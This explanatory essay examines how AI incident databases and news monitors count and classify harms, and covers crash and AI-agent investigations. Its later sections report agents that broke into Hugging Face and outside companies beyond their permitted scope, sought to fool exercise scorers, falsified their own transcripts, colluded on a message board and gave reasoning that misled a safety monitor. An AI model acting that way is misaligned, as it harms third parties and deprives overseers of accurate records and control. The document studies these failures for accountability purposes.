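Many users treat entries in these archives as verified findings. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* cites two studies that built classifications from reported incidents, one of privacy risks from 321 cases and one of system failures from 283. Such work assumes that the reports reflect real harms. One false report has little effect on a list of possible failures if true reports describe the same kind of failure, but false reports matter more when incidents are counted. *Underwriting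 the Agent Economy* (2026) uses AIID data in an index for insurers that compares incidents with the growth of AI use. It acknowledges that public attention increases the number of reports and that routine failures may go unreported, and suggests that underreporting has the larger effect.

Labels for causes can mislead in the same way. Ezell and colleagues describe a chatbot that had insulted minority groups. Annotators worked from public reports, without the system's internal records, but classified it as a case of "distributional bias", which sounds like an engineer's diagnosis.

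The AIID's data fields refer to the "alleged deployer" and the "alleged harmed or nearly harmed parties". Agarwal and Nene drew up a standard format to replace the two archives' incompatible fields and make incidents easier to compare. They added fields for cause and severity, which neither archive had, and renamed the AIID's fields "application deployer" and "affected parties". Anyone who moved AIID records into the new format would lose the word "alleged" and present thousands of allegations as fact without checking them.

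## News monitors, automated classification and what counts show

Atherton (2026) reports in *AI Incident Roundup* that the AIID added 148 incidents from May to July 2026, or fewer than two a day. The OECD's monitor, AIM, adds about as many in a week because it uses software to read the news. The OECD's methodology page gives two figures for how many incidents and hazards AIM adds a day, about 10 and about 30. The higher figure fits the monitor's growth better, since Mengesha and colleagues counted 14,530 entries around the middle of 2026 and there were about 18,935 by 10 November.

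### From news feed to entry

AIM's raw material comes from Event Registry, a news platform that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into an "event". AIM retrieves the events tagged with concepts such as machine learning, self-driving cars or facial recognition, about 1,000 a day. Language models from OpenAI then do most of the work:

1. A small model, GPT-4o mini, reads Event Registry's summary of each event and discards those that seem irrelevant. A larger one, GPT-4o, sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
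2. The models repeat the sorting on the text of each article, and the event takes the most common label among its articles. In the OECD's example, an event that started as an incident becomes a hazard because two of its three articles describe a hazard.
3. Another model, o3-mini, writes a title and summary and fills in fields such as country, type of harm and severity. It works from three articles by different outlets, which AIM selects by the outlets' ranking in their own countries.
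4. AIM finds the ten existing entries whose summaries are most similar to the new one, and o3-mini decides whether any of them belongs with it.

The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* shows the model's explanation for each classification, so readers can check how it applied the definitions. Some entries from 9 and 10 November 2026 are clearly incidents, such as the case of a man convicted in Britain after using ChatGPT to forge documents for a fake £154 million takeover bid. Others fit the definitions less well. Entries classified as hazards include a forecast that Germany could lose 800,000 jobs to AI over 15 years and Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data centre components. Those classified as incidents include a survey in which 19.1 per cent of US workers replaced by AI had later been asked to return.

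The OECD defines a hazard as any circumstance that could plausibly lead to harm, so a model applying the definition has little basis for rejecting a forecast. Other entries contradict themselves. The summary of a police warning in Hyderabad mentions AI-assisted attacks "resulting in significant financial fraud", but the explanation below it calls the case a hazard because no harm has occurred yet.

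AIM used a different method before November 2024. The OECD's *Event Registry data* describes a purpose-built classifier that looked for a sentence about an AI incident, then used that sentence and the next two to categorise the incident. In tests it detected incidents well, with precision of 89 per cent (the share of its detections that were right) and recall of 90 per cent (the share of real examples it found). It was much worse at categorising them, choosing the correct type of harm only 57 per cent of the time and the correct severity 76 per cent. Its definition of an incident was also looser, and could include potential harm or a deviation from expected performance. The OECD is relabelling the older entries with the new method. Until it finishes, charts that cover periods before and after November 2024 combine counts produced by two different methods.

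### Ten rewrites against one correction

Suppose a news agency reports that Acme's vision software was guiding the arm in the invented accident near Leeds. Ten newspapers rewrite the agency's story without calling the depot. A reporter on a local paper calls and learns that another worker was steering the arm by joystick with the software switched off.

| Articles | What they report | Who checked it | Likely label |
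|---|---|---|---|
| Ten rewrites | Acme's AI software guided the arm | Only the agency, if anyone | Incident |
| One local report | A colleague steered the arm by hand | The reporter, with the depot | Unrelated |

The event is classified as an AI incident by ten votes to one. The local paper probably ranks below the national ones, so its article is unlikely to be among the three that o3-mini summarizes. A reader of the entry would then not learn that anyone had disputed the software's role.

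The ten rewrites add no evidence to the agency's original story. Suppose the agency names the wrong system in one story out of ten. If ten reporters had investigated separately, with the same error rate and independent errors, all ten would be wrong about once in ten billion cases. But the rewrites are all wrong whenever the agency is, which is one time in ten. The coverage therefore has only two sources, and the local reporter's is better because somebody at the depot knew who had been holding the joystick.

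The OECD introduced the vote to keep out irrelevant articles and make sure that an event's label matches its coverage. Voting is a reasonable way to establish what a group of articles is about. If all rewrites of an agency story shared a single vote, the Leeds case would be a tie, and a person could then look into it.

### How one event becomes several

AIM adds articles to an event for four days after Event Registry first registers it. The OECD warns that later articles are likely to be misclassified as a separate event. If the Leeds accident made the news in March, an inspector's report in May and a lawsuit in October could each produce another entry. The comparison with existing summaries should catch some of these duplicates, but a summary about a compensation claim may not closely resemble one about a crushed hand.

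One November entry shows how this can happen. It reports that Australia will set up an AI regulator after an OpenAI agent breached a health department website in June. The model labelled the entry an incident, dated 10 November, on the grounds that the breach had already happened and caused harm. If AIM already had an entry for the breach, it now has two. Either way, a monthly chart will show the June breach in November.

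*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 565 reports on 75 self-driving car incidents in the AIID and found a mean reporting delay of 170 days, which gives an idea of how long coverage can last. A late first report would not split an event in AIM, because the four days start with the first coverage. But an inquiry or trial can keep a case in the news for months, and that later coverage could be counted as a separate event.

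Mengesha and colleagues searched AIM for US cases in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found many duplicates and many composite stories, meaning articles that describe a general pattern or combine several cases.

| AIM entries on chatbots and self-harm in the US | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching entries | 8 | 77 |
| Individual cases left after removing duplicates and composite stories | 1 | 3 |

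The number of entries rose almost tenfold, while distinct cases rose from one to three. The much smaller AIID had six individual cases for 2025. A bigger collection is therefore not always more complete, at least with the filters that Mengesha and colleagues used.

### What MIT's tracker adds

The AI Incident Tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) classifies incidents from the AIID instead of monitoring the news. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, it covers 1,600 incidents. The AIID's editors have already decided which incidents to include and merged the reports on each one. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) explains how a language model reads the reports and assigns categories.

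| What the tracker classifies | Categories |
|---|---|
| Cause | Human, AI or other; intentional, unintentional or other; before deployment, after deployment or other |
| Kind of risk | Seven domains, such as malicious actors or discrimination and toxicity, each with subdomains |
| Harm | Ten types, including physical harm, financial loss and privacy infringement, each with its own severity rating |
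| Risk level under the EU AI Act | Unacceptable, high, limited or minimal |

The severity scales are not meant for comparing types of harm, so a 4 for financial loss is not necessarily as bad as a 4 for physical harm.

The model first summarises the incident, lists the reported harms and assigns the cause and domain. In a separate request, it rates severity from structured information about the harms. This leaves out the commentary in the original articles, which Mylius found had contributed to errors, and should make the rating less sensitive to a journalist's indignation. However, if the first step lists a harm that never occurred, the second step cannot check it against the articles.

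Spot checks suggested that the tool's severity rating was one or two points away from a human's for about 20 per cent of incidents. Some ratings differed by much more, partly because the original reports were sparse or inconsistent. The tool stores a short justification for each decision, so a reviewer can often work out what went wrong.

A tool like this can apply a new set of categories to the whole archive in one run, which would take human coders months. That makes it useful for research if its labels are about as good as the human coders' labels.

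### Measuring agreement beyond chance

The usual test of an automated classifier is to have a person and the model label the same incidents and count how often they agree. The raw percentage is misleading because two coders would sometimes agree even if both were guessing.

*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) gives enough figures to show the correction. A group of language models and one human coder, who had not seen the models' answers, decided whether each of 100 incidents was an example of overreliance, meaning that someone had trusted an AI system too much. The published rates imply these counts:

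| | Human: overreliance | Human: not overreliance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models: overreliance | 26 | 11 | 37 |
| Models: not overreliance | 11 | 52 | 63 |
| Total | 37 | 63 | 100 |

The models and the human agreed on 26 + 52 = 78 incidents. Each side answered "overreliance" 37 per cent of the time. If they had handed out their answers at random in those proportions, they would both have said yes in 0.37 × 0.37 = 13.7 per cent of cases and both no in 0.63 × 0.63 = 39.7 per cent. Expected agreement by chance is therefore about 53 per cent. Cohen's kappa, the most common corrected measure, is the share of the remaining distance that the coders covered:

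kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.78 − 0.53) ÷ (1 − 0.53) ≈ 0.53

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. By a widely used convention, 0.53 is "moderate". (The study also says that the models had labelled half of the sample as overreliance, which does not fit its figure of 37 per cent.)

Correcting for chance agreement matters most for rare categories. If two coders each mark five incidents out of 100 as fatal, with no overlap, they agree on 90 per cent of the incidents, but their kappa is about −0.05, slightly worse than chance.

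The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) used a weighted kappa for severity and EU risk level because these categories have an order. A 2 against a 3 therefore counts as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 4. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research each classified ten incidents. Their kappa was 0.56 for EU risk level and 0.31 for severity, so they often disagreed about how bad the harm was despite reading the same reports.

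The reviewers then discussed their differences and settled on consensus labels, which MIT compared with the answers of eight models. Several models matched or beat the human baseline on severity, cause and domain. On the EU risk level, four of the eight agreed with the consensus less often than chance would predict. MIT had one of the models, Claude Opus 4.6, read the models' explanations and suggest five clarifications to the instructions. With all five added to the instructions, Opus 4.6 reached the human baseline in every classification.

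The MIT AI Risk Initiative now describes the tracker's agreement with expert consensus as comparable to the agreement between two experts. But two experts reach only 0.31 on severity, so a model that matches them is about as inconsistent as they are. MIT also developed the clarifications on the same ten incidents it used for the test, so the result may not hold for new ones. It plans to set aside other incidents for testing.

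The comparison also favours the models. The human baseline measures agreement between two reviewers before they talked, while the models' score measures agreement with the label the reviewers settled on afterwards. Discussion removes some mistakes, so a model that made as many mistakes as one reviewer would probably agree with the final label more often than the reviewers had agreed with each other.

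Mengesha and colleagues avoided this problem by treating the model as one more rater and comparing all the raters in pairs. For self-driving cars, average kappa on whether an entry fully matched their question was 0.69 between the model and a human and 0.56 between two humans. For chatbots and self-harm, the figures were 0.81 and 0.68. But on the narrower question of whether a self-driving entry described the relevant harm, the model agreed with humans clearly less than they agreed with each other, at 0.51 against 0.80. Only three people rated entries for one topic and four for the other, and Mengesha and colleagues regard the exercise as a sanity check.

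### Agreed labels for unconfirmed events

Kappa measures agreement between labels and doesn't show whether the reported event happened. Two coders who read the agency's story about Leeds can agree perfectly on its labels even though the software was off. MIT told its reviewers to ignore anything they knew about an incident beyond the reports. This is the right instruction for testing a classifier, but it means that a reviewer who knew a report was false had to classify it as if it were true.

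Coders can even agree on a harm that no source reports. For *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, two researchers coded 499 incidents and resolved every disagreement through discussion. When a report did not make clear whether anyone had been harmed, they assumed the worst. For example, when a chatbot convinced a user to have their dog put down, they assumed that the decision was wrong and that the user had suffered significant harm. They disclose this rule, but a reader who sees only the totals cannot tell which harms were reported and which were assumed.

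Agreement also tends to be lower on causes than on harms. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, two coders independently labelled 150 of the study's 1,331 incidents involving children. Their agreement was acceptable for types of harm but only moderate for how the system had failed. This is to be expected, because press reports usually describe the victim's injury in more detail than the software. The coders later resolved their disagreements across the full data set, so the final counts do not show the lower agreement on failure types.

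Agreement between several models is even weaker evidence, since models trained on similar text may share the same mistakes. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* used models to sort security incidents into the categories of a well-known list of risks. A human reviewer who labelled 1,200 incidents without seeing the models' consensus disagreed with it in three quarters of cases. The reviewer's final decision overrode the consensus in only 553 cases, or 46 per cent, so in roughly 350 cases the reviewer seems to have switched to the models' label after seeing it. The models may have been right in those cases, or the reviewer may have deferred to them. A second reviewer could have helped settle this, but the study had only one.

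### Incidents as a share of AI news

The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (February 2026) sorts AIM's entries into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. It tracks each theme's share of the coverage over time and finds increasing, intermittent and declining patterns.

A theme's share of entries can fall even as its number of entries rises. If child safety accounts for 20 of 100 entries one year and 30 of 200 the next, its share falls from 20 to 15 per cent while its entries rise by half. The study is good evidence of what journalists were paying attention to, but it does not show that a theme with a shrinking share had become less dangerous.

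The OECD has also compared incidents with AI news as a whole. In a conference talk in January, the OECD (2026) reported that the number of incidents was rising but their share of all AI-related events remained stable. By November, the OECD stated on the monitor's front page that the share had gone down. Both statements may be true of different periods, and both imply that coverage of AI in general has grown at least as fast as coverage of AI incidents.

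Booth (2026) wrote in TIME that AI's potential to cause harm had become clearer, and cited a 50 per cent yearly rise in AI Incident Database (AIID) incidents from 2022 to 2024, or 2.25 times as many in two years. But ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and the growth in use since then could account for such a rise even if each product had become safer.

The volume of AI news is a poor substitute for a measure of exposure to AI, however, because it includes stories about product launches, share prices and election campaigns. If a stock market boom doubled the number of AI stories, the share about incidents would fall by half even if the number of incidents stayed the same. The stable share suggests that the press has not devoted more of its AI coverage to failures, but it doesn't show whether using AI has become more or less risky.

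Readers may also mistake a loose statement about trends for a measurement. Abraham and colleagues report that an informal AIID blog post described deepfake fraud as "now a default business model". Four days later, the Guardian reported in a headline that such fraud was taking place on an industrial scale and attributed the claim to a "study".

### Finding a denominator

Turning a count into a rate requires a measure of exposure, such as the number of robots in use, which was used to calculate the Swedish accident rate of the 1970s. For self-driving cars, Abraham and colleagues used the miles that companies report to California's Department of Motor Vehicles. They had no comparable measure for deepfakes, so they counted the stars, a kind of public bookmark, that programmers had given to eight deepfake projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. They halved the weight of each star every two years.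 Stars may indicate how popular the software is among programmers, but they are only a distant proxy for the number of frauds that criminals attempt.

Abraham and colleagues concluded that statistical models of this kind cannot determine risk on their own. Even for self-driving cars, the AIID had no incidents in 57 per cent of the months they studied. They propose that expert panels use the models as one input and place each type of incident in one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion", much as health agencies did with incomplete case numbers during the COVID-19 pandemic.

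Mengesha and colleagues start instead by making the question precise. Under their SORT framework, a question must specify the subject at risk, the opportunity for harm, the risk event to count, and the timeframe. It then takes the form "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?" Someone who asks whether self-driving cars are becoming more dangerous has to decide whether to count deaths or minor damage, and whether to divide the count by the number of cars, trips or miles.

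The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods, using the best evidence available:

| Tier | Method | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Direct measurement | An authoritative source publishes the figure |
| 2 | Combining partial sources | Several sources each cover part of the question |
| 3 | Asking experts for a plausible range | No public figures support even a rough estimate |
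| 4 | Abstaining | The range spans more than a factor of 100, or the experts cannot agree |

The weaker of the two estimates determines the confidence in the answer. If exposure and harm per unit of exposure both rise, the trend is "escalating". If exposure rises but harm per unit falls, it is "mitigating", even if total harm is still growing.

Self-driving cars are the easiest of their cases because NHTSA's crash reports provide a Tier 1 count of harm.

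| Self-driving vehicles in the US | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported crashes with injury or property damage | 537 | 1,021 |
| Estimated miles driven | 57 million | 187 million |
| Crashes per million miles | 9.4 | 5.4 |

The number of crashes nearly doubled, but the rate fell by more than 40 per cent. The mileage for 2025 is uncertain because Mengesha and colleagues extrapolated it from Waymo's announcements and averaged two estimates of the company's share of all self-driving miles, 49 and 68 per cent. The rate would be about 4.4 with the lower share alone and about 7.5 with the higher one, both below the 2024 rate. NHTSA's move in June 2025 to cut duplicate reports could explain part of the fall.

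The framework relies on comparisons over time partly because a constant bias cancels out. If the press always misses nine cases in ten, a doubling of reports still indicates a doubling of cases. But a new classifier, a change in the reporting rules or a sudden media interest in chatbots would alter the bias and make the comparison unreliable.

### Twelve entries and 10,014 harms

Mengesha and colleagues' main example is their estimate of how often chatbots respond harmfully to US users who seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. A language model estimated that the two matching AIID entries for 2024 involved two harmful conversations, and that the 12 for 2025 involved between 10,014 and 110,025.

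Both 2024 entries concerned a person who had died by suicide. Two composite stories from 2025 account for almost all of the increase. One was based on an OpenAI statement about how many users showed signs of suicidal thoughts, and the other on a review of chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote self-harm and other dangers. The lower figure appears to be a round 10,000 for the composites plus 14 for everything else.

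Counting entries would give a person's death the same weight as a story about thousands of users. But adding up the estimates makes the total depend almost entirely on two articles and a model's reading of them. Mengesha and colleagues treat such totals as a lower bound, arguing that actual harm cannot be less than what people have already recorded. That is doubtful here, because users who show signs of suicidal thoughts are counted among those exposed, and OpenAI's statement doesn't establish that the chatbot answered each of them badly.

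The doubt has little effect on their main estimates, which come from other sources and run to millions of harmful conversations a year. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15 per cent of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues applied this rate to all US chatbot users, putting their number at 34 million a week in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. They then multiplied the result by the share of bad responses, which they took to be 60 per cent until July 2025, 20 per cent in August and September, and 8 per cent from October.

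So all of the improvement came in the last five months of 2025, and the evidence for it is OpenAI's testing of its own models. The tests used "challenging" conversations, on which a chatbot probably does worse than usual, so the totals for both years may be too high. If the overestimate was similar throughout, the downward trend would still hold. The trend is less certain for other companies' chatbots, especially the companion apps popular with teenagers, for which Mengesha and colleagues had no comparable figures.

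### When the answer is to abstain

Mengesha and colleagues also asked how many large financial firms suffered data breaches from attacks that used AI. The yearly data breach report from Verizon, an American telecoms company, recorded 117 breaches at large financial firms in the year to October 2024 and 50 in the year after. Over the same period, breaches in the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. The drop among large firms probably reflects changes in who supplied data to Verizon, and the size of the firm was unknown for most of the breaches.

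No source recorded which attackers had used AI. There was also no measure of exposure, because attackers rarely disclose their methods and firms have little reason to publicise failed attacks. Mengesha and colleagues left both this trend and the one for deepfake scams unclassified.

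## Investigations of AI failures with access to logs

A machine's own records can often show whether AI was involved in a single accident, which the figures on data breaches at financial firms could not do. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, has long used flight recorders to explain air crashes, and it now uses similar methods for car crashes. It has the legal power to demand records, and it looks for causes rather than legal fault.

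### The crash at Spring, Texas

On 17 April 2021, a Tesla Model S left a residential street in Spring, a suburb of Houston, hit a drainage culvert, a manhole and a tree, and caught fire. Both men in the car died, and neither was in the driver's seat when rescuers found them. Local police soon said they believed that nobody had been driving. Shepardson and Jin later wrote for Reuters that the statement raised questions about Tesla's driver-assistance systems and drew wide coverage.

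The police had probably worked out where the men were sitting from where their bodies lay. The NTSB had better evidence.

| Evidence | What it showed |
|---|---|
| Steering wheel | An impact had bent it |
| Event data recorder, which stores the last seconds before a crash | Together with the wheel, that both front seats were occupied |
| Tests with a matching car on the same street | Cruise control could be switched on, but automatic steering could not |
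| Data supplied by Tesla | No use of Autopilot, and a rapid acceleration from 39 to 67 mph |

In October 2021, the NTSB announced that somebody had been in the driver's seat (NTSB, 2021). Its final report, published in February 2023, explained why the seat was empty afterwards. According to Fortune (2023), the 59-year-old driver had apparently hit the front air bag, deformed the steering wheel, and then moved to the back seat, though no one saw him do it.

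Autopilot requires both traffic-aware cruise control and automatic steering. NTSB (2021) had reported in May that the cruise control worked at the crash site but the steering did not, because the street had no lane lines. These tests ruled out Autopilot but not the cruise control on its own, so investigators needed data to determine whether it was in use. Shepardson and Jin quote the agency's finding of "no use of the Autopilot system at any time during this ownership period". Some of the data came from Tesla, as Engadget's *NTSB: Autopilot was not a factor in fatal Tesla Model S crash* points out, and Tesla had an obvious interest in the result. But Tesla did not control the lane markings or the bent wheel. The NTSB gave the probable cause as speeding, alcohol and the driver's failure to control the car.

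Large news outlets reported the correction 22 months after the crash, but some coverage still repeated the old story. CBS News used the headline "NTSB solves mystery of deadly Tesla crash with no one behind the wheel", although someone was behind the wheel at impact and the seat was empty only in the wreck. CBS News and Fortune ran almost the same text, so they count as one correction rather than two.

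An archive entry on the crash would have been defensible in April 2021 because police had made the allegation publicly. Under the AIID's current guide, an editor would have to rewrite or remove it, because the evidence no longer supports the claim that an AI system contributed.

The NTSB also releases early information, but labels it as preliminary and publishes it without determining the cause. It did so again in *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), released less than four weeks after a Tesla Model 3 crashed into a house in Katy, near Houston.

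### What Uber's car had detected in Tempe

The records cleared the software at Spring but implicated it in Tempe, Arizona, where a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg on 18 March 2018 as she walked a bicycle across a dark road. The local police chief said the next day that the crash would have been hard to avoid in any kind of car.

The NTSB's 2019 report on the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 showed that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her variously as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and discarded her tracked path each time it changed the label. It never identified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Someone who saw only the wreck, or the dark video that police released, might have concluded that the sensors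 had missed her.

Video from inside the car and phone data showed that the operator, whose job was to take over in an emergency, had been looking at her phone, which was streaming a television show. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor safety procedures and weak supervision of its operators among the contributing factors. Prosecutors charged the operator but not the company, and she later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The logs provided a second-by-second record of events, but dividing the responsibility required a separate judgement, which the NTSB and the prosecutors made for different reasons.

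### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking exercises broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. (An agent is a system that carries out long tasks with little supervision.) OpenAI investigated with help from outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. It also let three independent researchers into the investigation: two from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

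Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published their findings on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack.

The researchers had agreed to two days on OpenAI's premises and ended up spending six, because they kept reporting that their data was incomplete.

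| Visit | Agent transcripts | Message board entries | What the researchers could conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, later 285 | About 150,000, later 1.2 million | Nothing with confidence |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | 1.2 million | The transcripts covered a minority of the attack |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | 1.2 million | The transcripts covered nearly all of it |

The researchers tested completeness by drawing random messages from the board and searching the transcripts for the agent that wrote each one. With the 285 transcripts, they could trace only three of 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and put the coverage at roughly 30 per cent. With the final set, the researchers traced 99 of 100 messages to an agent, 93 of them to the exact action. This simple check does not require trusting the company's word, provided that the message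 archive is sound. The company had chosen the first transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, so a report based on them alone would have relied on a selection made by the organisation under investigation.

### How the researchers inferred motive

Each transcript included the agent's chain of thought, the text in which a model works out its next step. Wijk and colleagues used software to label the reasons that 100 agents gave around the time they joined the attack, and an agent could have several reasons.

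| Reason found in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, the program that marked the exercises, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60 per cent seemed mainly interested in the scorer, and about 30 per cent in solutions or earlier attempts. This fits the exercise designers' estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the exercises were impossible to solve in the intended way, since an agent with an impossible task had more use for a way to fool the scorer than for an answer key. The agents also wrote that the scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had obtained an answer. OpenAI had built no such check, but this mistaken expectation explains why so many of the agents tried to falsify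 their records.

The agents' reasoning also showed that they did not think the attack was part of the exercise. One acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

The percentages are less certain than the general picture because the two leading motives overlap and Wijk and colleagues had no time to check the labels in detail. The stated reasons also cannot show how the behaviour arose. One OpenAI researcher said the company had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they were willing to help each other, but training was outside the agreed scope.

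### Altered records and unreliable analysts

At least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, contained entries that an agent had deliberately falsified to show a result the real command had not produced. All the examples the researchers found were small, obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones. An earlier search for deception had missed the practice, and the researchers learned of it only on their third visit. If the inquiry had ended after two days as planned, they would probably have accepted the false entries as real.

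The message archive also had a weakness, because agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held it before OpenAI copied it on 20 July. Wijk and colleagues found failed attempts to delete messages but no successful ones, and thought the archive was unlikely to have changed much.

A single transcript could run to millions of words or word fragments, so the researchers left most of the reading to an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which also accounted for about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. It produced over a thousand pages of analysis, which contained serious mistakes. It overlooked a large amount of data for a draft chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and once failed to make clear that an agent had disguised a malicious act with an innocent description. The researchers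 saw no sign that the model had lied to them, but doubted they would have noticed if it had. They judged that people with enough time would have avoided most of its errors, but they could not have covered the material in six days without it.

The agreed period ended on 13 July. According to Fortune (2026), the activity that led to the breach began in May, and OpenAI has said that the agents compromised more of its own systems after 13 July. Wijk and colleagues did not examine that earlier activity or the later compromises. The agreement also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and of its own investigation, so their report does not endorse either.

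### Anthropic's investigation of its own models

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed that it had checked 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which a model had broken into real organisations' systems. An outside firm had built the tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access.

In August, staff collecting material for METR found a set of transcripts that the search had missed, including a fourth incident. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those without finding another case of similar severity. The gap might have gone unnoticed for longer if no outsider had asked for the data.

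In July, Anthropic had called the incidents closer to operational failures because the models' reasoning repeatedly described the internet as a simulation. In its September assessment, the company withdrew that interpretation and conceded that it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed. It instead blamed the models' recklessness and their biased reasoning, a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way let them continue the task.

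The strongest evidence comes from replaying the transcripts. The researchers went back to a chosen point, changed one thing in the record, and let the model continue many times. This let them test by experiment whether the model would have acted differently but for that one thing. Investigators can't rerun a fatal car crash or a factory accident in this way. The researchers learned the most from replaying Claude Mythos 5, whose behaviour also worried them more than any other model's.

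| Change to the transcript | What Mythos 5 did |
|---|---|
| Added signs that the systems were real | Wrote far more often that they might be real, but continued about as often |
| Added an unambiguous statement that a system was on the public internet | Never continued by the same route, though it looked for a simulated alternative in 22 per cent of replays |
| Added a reminder of the permitted targets just before the action | Stopped in 90 per cent |
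| Added the same reminder three turns earlier | Stopped in 40 per cent |

Signs that the systems were real did not make the model more cautious, so a sincere belief in the simulation does not seem to be the whole explanation. But an unambiguous statement of this did stop it from continuing as before, so its beliefs about what was real still made some difference. In a separate test, other copies of the model reviewed the same evidence one piece at a time and classified 79 per cent of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly reached that conclusion in about 1 per cent of its actions.

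Replays also show that a single log can be misleading. An internal research model had recognised a real company's name and stopped its attack, but when the researchers replayed the transcript from that point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time. In the third incident, Claude Opus 4.7 had identified its target as a real company but assumed the attack was allowed because the company shared a name with the fictional target. Clues that nobody had authorised the attack made the model much less likely to proceed.

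Much remains uncertain. The replays simulated the outside world's responses, and other AI models graded most of the results. The models answered questions about their beliefs differently depending on the wording. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 13 per cent of its answers normally and in 27 per cent when told that the answer was private. Tools for reading a model's internal activity found some signs of unspoken doubts, but these tools can produce false explanations, and the company treated the results as weak evidence. The company found no single root cause in the model's training and had not yet studied the fourth incident in depth.

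METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents independently. The initial term is eight weeks, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with the investigators.

### The evidence an investigator of AI agents needs

Ezell and colleagues anticipated many of these difficulties in 2025. They describe three kinds of cause, with the system's design and the circumstances of its task leading to the agent's own error. They ask for logs, details of the agent's tools, documentation of the system and access to it. Their framework shows where the inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in had ample information and where it did not.

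| Possible cause | What to look at | What Wijk and colleagues had |
|---|---|---|
| System | Training data and feedback, training method, the developer's standing instructions, and the code that connects the model to its tools | Little: training was out of scope, and they could not run the main model |
| Context | The task and its limits, the tools and their permissions, and the information the agent received | The task instructions and explanations from OpenAI staff |
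| The agent's own errors | Actions and written reasoning, in order | About 1,300 transcripts, with most times reconstructed |

Causes inside an AI system are the hardest for an outsider to find. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Its developer, xAI, traced this to a change in the chatbot's standing instructions, which users cannot normally see. Even a developer with access may not find a definite cause. When an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering in April 2025, the company suspected that several changes had caused the problem only in combination, though each had looked beneficial.

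Ezell and colleagues also cite evidence that developers can make a model's written reasoning less reliable through training. If training penalises a model for writing about cheating, the model may learn to cheat without mentioning it in its reasoning. An investigator therefore needs to know how the developer trained the model before deciding how far to trust that reasoning.

### From a steel pole to a transcript

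In 1984, the NIOSH team in Michigan could see the steel pole but could only guess why the operator had gone near it. By contrast, investigators of an AI agent's failure can read thousands of its stated reasons, but the agent may have altered the record, and the reasons may be excuses. Such excuses misled one of Anthropic's automated monitors. It flagged about half of Mythos 5's actions when the model's reasoning was removed, but only about 1 per cent when the reasoning was included, because references to a simulation led it to treat the actions as harmless.

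The Michigan robot was still in place a month after the death, but OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the main model after the break-in. This was sensible for security, but it meant that Wijk and colleagues could not replay the model's decisions as Anthropic had done with Mythos 5. Findings about one version may also not apply to the next. In simulated tests modelled on its incidents, Anthropic recorded severely harmful actions in 82 per cent of runs with Mythos 5 and in 33 per cent with its successor, Mythos 5.1. Even that comparison is uncertain, because a model that correctly recognises a test as a simulation may behave differently in a real setting.

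NIOSH needed the employer's permission to enter the plant, and METR needed OpenAI's. Neither could have insisted on access, whereas the NTSB could have compelled Tesla or Uber to hand over records. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. It limited quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, although the researchers' private version had more than 100. Wijk and colleagues were allowed to say whether OpenAI had removed anything important, and they stated that it had not, apart from omissions marked in the text. They admitted that they did not want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators and that this had influenced their drafting and editing, but they stood by their conclusions.

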